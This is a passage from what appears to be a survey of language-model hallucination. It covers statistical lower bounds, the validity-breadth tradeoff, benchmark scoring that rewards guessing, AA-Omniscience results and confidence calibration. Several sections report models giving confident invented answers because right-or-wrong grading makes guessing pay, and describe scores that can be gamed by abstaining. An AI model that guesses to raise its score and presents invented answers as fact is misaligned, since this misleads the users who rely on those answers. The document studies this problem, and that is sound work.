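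The proof adds the errors the judge accepts to the errors it rejects. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a fraction f of the errors and wrongly rejects a fraction m of real text. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so these errors make up at least f of its output. Rejected texts make up at least m − δ of its output. At most |V|/|E| of the output can be rejected valid text, because there are at most |V| such texts and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. Rejected errors therefore make up at least m − |V|/|E| − δ of the output. The model's total error rate is then at least f + m − |V|/|E| − δ, where f + m is twice the judge's misclassification rate because the test is half valid and half wrong.

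When facts follow no pattern, the judge can do no better than chance, so its error rate is 50%, and twice that is 100%. The model will then be wrong nearly every time unless one of the other two terms is large. For most kinds of fact |V|/|E| is small, since there are far more ways to be wrong than right. Pretraining also tends to make δ small, because if a model gave the accepted texts too little probability overall, raising it would improve the model's score on the training objective.

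This kind of calibration concerns how often a model writes certain texts, which is different from the calibration a user cares about. It is a weak condition, since a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero despite containing no knowledge. An assistant can be well calibrated in the everyday sense and still abstain whenever its confidence is low, so the theorem gives a developer no reason to avoid well-calibrated confidence scores.

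### The birthday case

Suppose a model's training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are about someone whose birthday appears only once. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This assumes the questions mention each person about as often as the training text does.

The share of people who appear once in the training text is an estimate of how often a question will be about someone whose birthday never appeared there. The model may answer correctly about the people who appear once, because it may have memorised their birthdays, but for someone whose birthday never appeared, it has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing right. It guesses because it imitates its training text, in which writers who mention a birthday usually state the date.

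The exact bound subtracts three terms from the 20%. The first is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, because each person has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. The second is δ. The third allows for chance and equals (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This third term is about half a point with a billion examples and almost 12 points with a million, so if δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion examples and about 8% with a million. The theorem is therefore informative only for large bodies of text. The paper also describes a calibrated model that errs on only about 20% of the questions, so with enough data the bound is close to the best possible.

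Unlearnable facts are only one source of error. A model may also be the wrong kind for its task. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two could not tell whether "out of her mind" or "out of his mind" was correct when the pronoun came much earlier. Under the theory, their error rate on such a pair is at least half. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and got it right. Unusual questions and errors in the training text also cause mistakes.

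### Ways around the bound

The bound applies to base models that imitate text well. It doesn't imply that every assistant must hallucinate, as Kalai and colleagues point out. They describe a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, and neither does a model that always abstains, although nobody would use it. Both have a large δ because their output looks nothing like ordinary text, so the bound sets no minimum error rate for them.

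Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether deliberately raising miscalibration reduces hallucination. They first trained simple word-pair models on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then trained small language models, including T5-Small, on invented biographies. When they repeated 5% of T5-Small's training examples ten times each late in training, the model became overconfident about those examples and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

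The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same after the change. Under ordinary training, accuracy kept improving slowly while hallucination remained high, so the developer of such a model has to accept slightly lower accuracy to reduce hallucination, or the reverse. The method is also fragile. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition cut it by 8% to 10%. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody would deploy them as assistants.

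*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) shows that, within Kalai and Vempala's framework, even a model that gives up calibration can avoid hallucination altogether only if it never writes anything absent from its training data. If at most one in 1,000 of the statements the model has not seen is true, the paper's theorem implies that, with 95% probability, at least 98% of the model's new statements are false. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps writing new statements.

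This result depends on the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for arithmetic or anything else where a model can infer new truths from old ones. Das and Srivastava also note that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new statements. Post-training can supply such feedback, so the result is best read as a limit on learning from text alone.

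### Validity and breadth

A model that repeats a few safe statements makes few errors but leaves out most of what is true. Theorists call avoiding errors validity or consistency, and they call covering more of what is true breadth. They study the conflict between the two with a game that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An opponent secretly chooses a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm tries to produce a valid string it has not been shown. It wins if it eventually stops making errors.

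Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can always win if the languages in the collection can be put in a numbered list. However, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) explain in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that the output of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own algorithm starts out broad but contains errors, then narrows to become valid. This narrowing is called mode collapse. An assistant with the same fault might give correct recipes, but only for pancakes.

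Whether a model can avoid errors and still have breadth depends on how breadth is defined. Kalavasis and colleagues require the algorithm to be able to produce every valid string it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or miss part of what is valid. A better result is possible under a weaker standard. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Wei later found an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and still covers at least half of the language, for any collection of languages that can be put in a numbered list. Half is the most that any algorithm can guarantee, because the opponent may reveal the other half first.

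Panigrahi and colleagues allow the algorithm to keep making errors forever at a limited rate. An algorithm can handle some uncountable collections only with this allowance. For every error rate above zero, they construct a collection that an algorithm can handle at that rate but at no lower one. They also construct a collection for which an algorithm can make only finitely many errors while covering a vanishing share of the language, and allowing more errors would not raise that share. Accepting more hallucination therefore doesn't always increase breadth. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion about avoiding errors. It adds a requirement that breadth be timely, and finds that hallucination helps a model to learn with breadth and can be minimised but not eliminated.

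Panigrahi and colleagues also point out that an algorithm that repeats its correct strings can have a low error rate even if most of the different strings it produces are wrong. If a model writes 1,000 statements, of which 900 repeat the same ten truths and 100 are separate falsehoods, its hallucination rate is 10% when every statement is counted and 91% when repeats are counted only once.

These results concern abstract sets of strings, and the game doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer. For a question with one right answer, an assistant needs only one valid reply, so breadth hardly matters. Breadth matters more when a pharmacist asks for every drug that interacts with a new prescription, because a short list of correct names may leave out a dangerous one.

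### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that it does so incompletely because developers want good results on tests that give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. Under that rule, an answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and "I don't know" scores zero. A random birthday, for example, scores 1/365 of a point on average. Some answer always has a probability above zero, so abstaining is never the best response.

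Assistant B got 60 of 100 questions right, got 10 wrong and abstained on 30. If it guessed on those 30 and one guess in five was right, it would have 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones. Its score on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would rise by six points. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, its score would fall from 50 to 32.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Eight of the ten came from two prominent leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

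The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with faults such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this does not remove the incentive to guess. A model that stated 0% confidence in every answer would get a perfect calibration score if all its answers were wrong, and the worst possible score if they were all correct.

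The ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for their influence. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and some of them accept "I don't know". The review shows that well-known tests reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing results from that reward. Measuring this would require training the same model under different grading rules and comparing the results. Any developer who trains for these scores has an incentive to encourage guessing, but can also reward abstention in training and accept a lower place on the leaderboard.

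### Stated confidence targets

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored. Each question would come with a confidence target t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. By the earlier formula, answering then raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above t. The table gives the average score for an answer at three levels of confidence.

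| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and in earlier versions of the American SAT. Many hallucination tests also penalise errors, but most don't state the size of the penalty in their instructions. When it is unstated, a cautious model scores best under one penalty and a bold one under another, and developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. If the instructions state the penalty, one model can in principle do best at every penalty by adjusting how often it answers.

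Kalai and colleagues also want the targets added to tests developers already care about, such as SWE-bench. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the well-known tests still rewarded guessing.

In what the paper calls behavioural calibration, the assistant abstains whenever its confidence is below the target t and otherwise answers. The paper's description mistakenly has the model abstain when its probability of being right is above the target, but the scoring rule makes the intended meaning clear. The assistant never has to state a probability, which avoids remarks such as "I'm 1/365 certain that it's 7 March". Testers can ask the same questions with several targets and check whether the answers become fewer and more reliable as the target rises.

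An assistant can pass such a check without being useful. Assistant A, which labels every answer "71% sure", would satisfy the definition at every target. Stated targets remove a reason to guess, but an assistant still needs good discrimination to choose which questions to leave unanswered. Later experiments test whether models adjust to a stated penalty at all.

### Search, severity and personal facts

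Web search can let a model look up facts it never learned, and Kalai and Vempala see their result as a reason to let models consult a database of facts while they write. Search doesn't change the scoring, however, so an assistant graded only as right or wrong still does best by guessing when it finds nothing useful. Search also doesn't help much with miscounted letters. In OpenAI's companion article, Kalai and colleagues add that some questions have no available answer, so accuracy will never reach 100% however good models and search become. An assistant that never hallucinates would therefore have to abstain sometimes.

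The theory also counts every error equally, whether a biography gets one date wrong or invents a criminal conviction. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider it impractical to match penalties to the likely harm. A stated target makes a benchmark fairer to cautious models, but does not settle which target the developer of a medical assistant should choose. Their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") also leave out useful replies such as hedged answers and clarifying questions. If someone asks about "phones" and means landlines, an answer about mobiles is an error that no grader could detect from the question and answer alone.

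A user's own circumstances are an extreme case of arbitrary facts. Almost nobody's nut allergy appears in a model's training text, and no rule would let the model infer it. If the assistant has no record of the allergy, it can only ask or guess. If the record is in its context, the statistical argument no longer applies. Kalai and Vempala make this point about errors that contradict a supplied document, since a system can in principle find them by comparing its output with the document. By the same reasoning, better engineering could fix an assistant that contradicts its own notes about a user, whereas a base model's errors about strangers' birthdays result from gaps in its training text.

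## Tests of factual accuracy and hallucination

AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist knowledge by Jackson and colleagues, deducts a point for a wrong answer, which most well-known benchmarks do not. Artificial Analysis has published the results since November 2025. It lists accuracy and hallucination rate separately, so the results show how much the two can diverge.

### How AA-Omniscience works

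The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation, then remove or rewrite the unclear ones. GPT-5 dropped a question about the date on which the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because it tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. The researchers also tested models from many companies on the questions and used the results to keep the set difficult.

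Every question has a short, exact answer. For example, one asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is graded as right, "25" as partly right, "28.0" as wrong, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted. The model works without tools. Its instructions are to give only the answer and to admit when it doesn't know, because that is better than being wrong. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating how many points a wrong answer loses, but the instructions don't include this.

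A second model grades the replies, and three measures follow from the counts:

accuracy = right / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right)

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The index runs from −100 to 100. Partly right answers and abstentions neither raise nor lower it, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

The grader has to be strict, and some of its verdicts don't match what a user would call a hallucination. Its instructions give an example in which a model answers "1.5" for a software version when the full answer is "1.5.0", and the grader must mark this wrong. In another example, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, one of whom is correct. The grader must mark this as not attempted, so the model gets no credit for a useful hint.

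### The most accurate model and the most cautious one

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index score, with 36% accuracy. For every 100 questions, GPT-5 got three more right than Claude 4.1 Opus and about 18 more wrong. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with an index score of 13, mainly because of its higher accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that the model's accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's.

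Artificial Analysis now uses version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, released in October 2026. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for this version, which leaves out those that had become too easy. Most models therefore score lower on it than on version 1. In early December 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on both the index and accuracy. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate.

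In the table, figures marked ≈, ≤ or ≥ are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Version and date | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (share of questions not fully right) | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1, Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | ≈49% | ≈−10 |
| Grok 4 | 1, Nov 2025 | 39% | 64% | ≈39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1, Nov 2025 | 36% | 48% | ≈31% | 4.8 |
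| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1, Nov 2025 | 16% | 26% | ≈22% | ≈−6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1, Nov 2025 | ≈53% | ≈85% | ≈40% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1, Sept 2026 | 65.4% | 63.6% | ≈22% | ≈43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1, Sept 2026 | 67.2% | 72.6% | ≈24% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 1, Sept 2026 | ≤63% | 51% | ≥19% | ≤43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1, Dec 2026 | 79% | ≈57% | ≈12% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 1.1, Dec 2026 | ≤66% | 4% | ≤4% | ≤64 |

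Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but is far more likely to invent an answer when it can't answer correctly. Its accuracy and index score imply a hallucination rate of about 57%, though because of rounding the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Gemini is not among the top three models on the index, the lowest of which scored 64, and this puts an upper limit on its accuracy. If Gemini answered half the questions correctly, it would get about 2% of all questions wrong, and would be the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than 2.9 times as much harm as a right one does good.

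The most accurate model has rarely had the lowest hallucination rate. Shortly before Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, the page that Jackson and colleagues maintain had a different leader on each measure: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest index score (33), GPT-5.5 the highest accuracy (57%), and Grok 4.20 the lowest hallucination rate (17%).

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate in December, at 8%. After GPT-6 Astra's release in September, Artificial Analysis listed the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B at 1%, the lowest rate on version 1. Accuracy on this test tends to rise with model size, so a model that small probably answers few questions correctly and abstains on nearly all the rest. If it answered five questions in 100 correctly, it would abstain on more than 90, yet its index would be about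 4, close to the highest score in the table at launch.

### Does more knowledge mean more guessing?

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and was more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5, but had a higher hallucination rate. It got about 1.8 more questions right in every 100 and 1.8 more wrong, which left the index unchanged. On these questions, Fable 5.1 was slightly better if only right answers count, but Fable 5 was better if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

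Claude Opus 5 also answered more often when it was uncertain. Its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, but its index score rose by 7 points because it answered more questions correctly. A buyer who looked only at the hallucination rate would have thought the model had got worse.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's and that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. Together with the index, these figures imply at least 19 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Most of the gain therefore came from withholding or correcting bad answers.

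Over the whole year, the leading model's accuracy doubled from 39% to 79%, even though the later questions are harder. The tendency to guess changed less. Grok 4 gave a wrong answer to 64% of the questions it didn't get right, and Fable 5.2 does so for about 57%. False answers still fell from 39 to about 12 per 100 questions, mainly because Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly. Such a model becomes risky again when users ask about topics more obscure than those in the test.

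Small differences between these scores mean little. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a hallucination rate of 55% for Fable 5 in June, but Artificial Analysis reported 63.6% in September. This gap may come from a change Artificial Analysis (2026) made to its grading in August, which it described as a minor update to make grading more robust. The June score also partly reflects Claude Opus 4.8, which handled 9% of the questions because Anthropic's system passes some requests to it for safety reasons (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

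Sampling error affects both measures too. With 3,000 questions, an accuracy of 79% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. The hallucination rate is calculated only from the 630 or so questions that Fable 5.2 didn't get right, so its margin is about 4 points. This margin will widen as models improve, because the rate will be calculated from fewer questions.

### What the scoring rewards

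The index assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, so in the earlier notation k is 1 and the confidence threshold is 50%. That threshold is too strict for trivia and far too lenient for questions about a child's medicine. Claude 4.1 Opus, which led at launch, would have scored below zero with k above about 1.15. Fable 5.2 stays above zero until k reaches about 6.6. A buyer can calculate the score for any k from the accuracy and the share of wrong answers, which is more useful than the published index.

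Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth of 36, which is another weakness of the test. No model did so. The most cautious attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious 65%. The researchers suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer. This would lower a silent model's rank, but it would also reward more guessing, because models would gain on average by answering whenever they were more than 33% confident. Silence ranked so high mainly because the other models did so poorly. With a penalty of one point, a user who loses nothing by getting no answer would have been better off with silence than with 33 of the 36 models. The problem has largely gone away now that the leading models score above 60.

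A less obvious fault is that Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models, can reward a model slightly more for replacing a wrong answer with an abstention than with a right answer. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. If Fable 5.2 got 79 questions right and 12 wrong out of 100, it would earn 10.04 of the 15 available points. Turning one wrong answer into a right one would raise this to 10.25, while turning it into an abstention would raise it to 10.28. The hallucination rate falls less after the right answer because the remaining errors are divided by a smaller number of questions.

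A model that never answers would earn 5 of the 15 points under this scheme, just above the 4.85 that GPT-5's launch results would earn. The AA-Omniscience index does not have this fault, since correcting a wrong answer gains two points and withholding it gains one. Changes in the weights also show that the question is unsettled. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that accuracy and hallucination each had a weight of 6.25% in January 2026, but by June Artificial Analysis (2026) was giving accuracy 8% and hallucination 4%.

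The choice of questions limits what the scores mean. The researchers selected questions that were difficult for leading models, so a hallucination rate of 57% does not mean an assistant invents an answer in more than half of its everyday failures. All the questions are in English, and many come from American or British sources. GPT-5 wrote them, which may favour models from the same family, though GPT-5's own poor score at launch suggests any advantage was small.

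An overall score can also mislead a specialist. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital would learn more from scores on the health questions than from the overall ranking. The published 10% of the questions includes too few from each field to compare models this way.

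### Short factual questions

SimpleQA, OpenAI's older test of short facts, has questions closer to general trivia. It reports an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model gets right, instead of deducting points. Jackson and colleagues rejected this measure because they wanted to penalise wrong answers more heavily.

The choice of formula can change the ranking. Assistants A and B from the earlier example have almost identical F-scores, 70.7% and 70.6%, but B leads on the index by 50 to 42. In OpenAI's 2025 results, o4-mini was more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but had a lower F-score, 24% compared with 30%. The gap would be much wider on the AA-Omniscience formula, with o4-mini at −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini at −4. All three measures use the same answers, so a published ranking may depend on the formula as much as on the models.

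### Answers checked against a document

Document-based tests differ on whether a hallucination must contradict the document or need only lack support in it. MLCR-AA asks 60 questions about long, fragmented medical records, and a panel of three AI judges passes an answer if it is complete and no claim in it contradicts the record. Under that rule, an invented detail could pass if the record didn't mention the subject. Harvey LAB-AA sets 120 legal tasks and checks the work against the source documents. One material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement.

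The rule gives a model no reason to abstain, because a blank page scores zero, the same as a memorandum with an invented clause. However, it does discourage a model from adding unsupported claims to work that would otherwise pass.

GDP.pdf, a test of professional work with long PDF files, has no separate hallucination rate. Its 100 tasks draw on 4,592 pages, and a model passes only if its answer meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate in September 2026, at 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 41 percentage points lower than Sol's, but its pass rate on GDP.pdf was only four points higher. Guessing less often about obscure facts evidently did little to improve the other skills that document work requires.

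The leading models may also rank differently from one test to another. Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Astra on closed-book questions, but Astra led on GDP.pdf. The two tests differ in many ways, including length and grading, so nobody can attribute this reversal to hallucination alone. The reversal is still a reason for a law firm to choose a model by its work on documents rather than its recall.

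Some of these tests discourage giving up. AA-Briefcase gives agents several weeks' worth of office projects and lets them abandon an impossible task, but the instructions for that option include "Do not use it to escape difficulty." AA-Briefcase has the same 15% weight in the Intelligence Index as AA-Omniscience, which instructs the model that admitting ignorance is better than making an error. Discouraging agents from giving up suits work that a colleague will review, but a developer who trains for both tests needs the model to recognise which situation it is in.

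### Long answers and conversations

Some tests of long replies, such as the one in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, count the replies that contain any error, not the number of false claims. Suppose one model writes replies of ten claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and another writes replies of 40 claims, each with a 99% chance. If errors are independent, 18% of the first model's replies contain an error, compared with 33% of the second's. The second model scores worse on this kind of test, even though its individual claims are more accurate and it gives the user more information.

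The hallucination rates in OpenAI's launch announcement put Astra ahead of Sol, as AA-Omniscience does, but the size of the lead depended on when the announcement was read. Forlini found that when the announcement briefly listed Astra's rate as 2%, it listed Sol's as 9.4%, which made Sol's rate almost five times Astra's instead of about three times.

HealthBench Professional grades replies to 525 health conversations against a list of criteria and adjusts the score for length. It measures whether a reply is good overall, and an invented fact is only one possible fault. In the updated figures Forlini reports, Fable 5.1 scored 58.1% and Opus 5 scored 56.4%. Fable 5.1 was also more accurate on AA-Omniscience, where Opus 5 left more questions unanswered. The HealthBench scores don't show which model invents fewer facts.

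### Assistants that can search

Many assistants can look up a fact before they answer, but AA-Omniscience does not allow this. Jackson and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a model needs knowledge to search well. Their launch announcement gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

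They also suggest that cautious models with little knowledge may suit systems with search, because such models can detect when a search is needed. Suppose an assistant searches only when it would otherwise abstain or give a partial answer, and that it then finds the right answer 80% of the time and abstains otherwise. Based on its launch results, Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy would rise from 16% to about 66%, because it so often abstained or answered partially. GPT-5's would rise only from 39% to about 48%, because it answered most of the remaining questions wrongly instead of abstaining. It would still give 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with Haiku's 22.

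If the assistant searches before every answer, the difference in recall matters much less. Its errors then come mainly from unreliable pages and from misreading good ones, which closed-book tests don't measure. Tests on supplied documents are a better guide for such an assistant, though they don't measure whether it can find the right document.

Search will sometimes find nothing, and then a model's tendency to guess matters again. If models behave after a failed search as they do on AA-Omniscience, one with GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81% would give about eight false answers to ten questions whose answers are neither online nor in its memory. One with Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4% would usually give none. That assumption needs testing, because irrelevant search results might make a model more or less willing to guess.

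## Tests of confidence and abstention

To abstain at the right times, an assistant needs a confidence score that separates its likely right answers from its likely wrong ones, and it has to act on that score. Either part can fail without the other. Researchers test the score by comparing it with whether the answers were correct. They test whether the assistant acts on it by penalizing wrong answers and recording which questions the assistant declines.

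### Measuring a confidence score

Suppose a model gives N answers. Let qᵢ be its confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups by confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between confidence and success:

ECE = Σ (group size / N) × |share of the group that is right − average confidence in the group|

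The Brier score needs no groups:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

The usual measure of discrimination, the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one, goes by the name AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A tie counts as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

A perfect score has an ECE and a Brier score of 0 and an AUROC of 1, against 0.5 for random scores.

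Suppose seven of ten answers are right. Method 1 gives five answers a confidence of 60%, and three of those are right. It gives the other five 80%, and four are right. Its calibration is perfect, but it discriminates poorly between right and wrong answers. Of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence in eight and ties in ten. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 13/21. Method 2 gives every right answer 95% and every wrong one 75%, so its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is poor.

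| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.26 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 1 |
| Best available cut-off releases | 4 right, 1 wrong | 7 right, 0 wrong |

A buyer who looked only at ECE would choose Method 1 and throw away three right answers to avoid two wrong ones. (Ten answers are far too few for a real test, because a group of five can match its confidence by luck.)

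### Where the score comes from

One source of a confidence score is the model's own token probabilities. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. The score reflects wording as well as truth. If a model splits probability between "NYC" and "New York", the score drops although both are right.

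Token probabilities can also be too high when a model reasons first, because it has usually reached an answer before it writes the final version. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, the best of the methods compared, but an ECE of 0.36. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False".

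The second source is the confidence the model states, either as a percentage or in hedging words such as "probably". Testers can use this with any product because it needs only the text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that stated percentages are better calibrated than token probabilities in post-trained models. But stated confidence can still be no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, as in the model that Damani and colleagues tested, where it had an AUROC of 0.50. Hedging words are harder to test because a tester must first decide what number "probably" stands for, and users may read it differently.

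The point at which a model states its confidence also matters. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) measured how well models judge a mathematics problem before they start reasoning about it. One version, fine-tuned on long worked solutions, had an average AUROC of 0.53 across four tests.

The third source is agreement between repeated answers. A tester asks the same question several times and checks how often the answers match. A refined version, semantic entropy, first groups the answers by meaning, so that "NYC" and "New York" count as agreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared it with token probabilities on nine combinations of model and test. Of the answers withheld using token probabilities, 59% were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld using semantic entropy. Semantic entropy requires several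 runs for every question.

Checking whether a model's answers agree can't expose an error that the model repeats. Huang and colleagues resampled wrong answers that models had given with near certainty, and the models repeated 68% of these errors. In Hintsanen (2026), *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, a filter based partly on agreement let through seven of ten answers to questions whose two sources contradicted each other, because the model had consistently followed one source.

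### Post-training and calibration

In the best-known early result, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's probabilities matched its success rate well on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training made the match worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as evidence that post-training can hurt calibration even while accuracy improves. The 2026 paper attributes part of the harm to the conversational format, since post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user.

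Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 22,267 factual questions, with five pairs of base and post-trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. ECE rose in every pair, from 0.018 to 0.262 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence grew 10 to 35 times, but this overstates the change for a user because right answers at that confidence also became more common. If the confidence were reliable, at most 5% of these answers would be wrong. The actual share was 3% to 4% before post-training and 11% to 26% afterwards.

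The prompts explain some of this, because the base models were given a few sample questions and answers, while the post-trained models received the question as a chat message. But when three of the post-trained models were given the same plain prompts as their base versions, they still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points in the main comparison, so some of the higher ECE comes from the models being wrong more often without becoming less confident.

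Damage to the ranking of answers would matter more, because rescaling can't repair it, but the evidence that post-training causes such damage is mixed. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* followed four families of open models through post-training. Between supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) and preference tuning (training on which replies people or other models prefer), overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 points, while accuracy was almost unchanged. Rescaling with one adjustable number removed nearly all of the added calibration error, and AUROC, which measures the ranking, changed by at most 0.016. However, Huang and colleagues found that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones.

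Zhang and colleagues got good results from semantic entropy with post-trained models, so post-training doesn't always remove the signal. A developer has to measure it for each model.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, having it try many answers and rewarding only the correct ones. On questions like those in training, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model was still highly confident but was right more often. On other kinds of question, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

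Post-training can avoid this result. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes another round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, partly on the model's own correct solutions. The resulting model averaged an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879 across the tasks. Huang and colleagues limited how strongly preference tuning could push a model towards the preferred reply. This cut errors made with near-certainty by up to 35% compared with ordinary preference tuning, without lowering general reasoning scores.

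### Telling a model what an error costs

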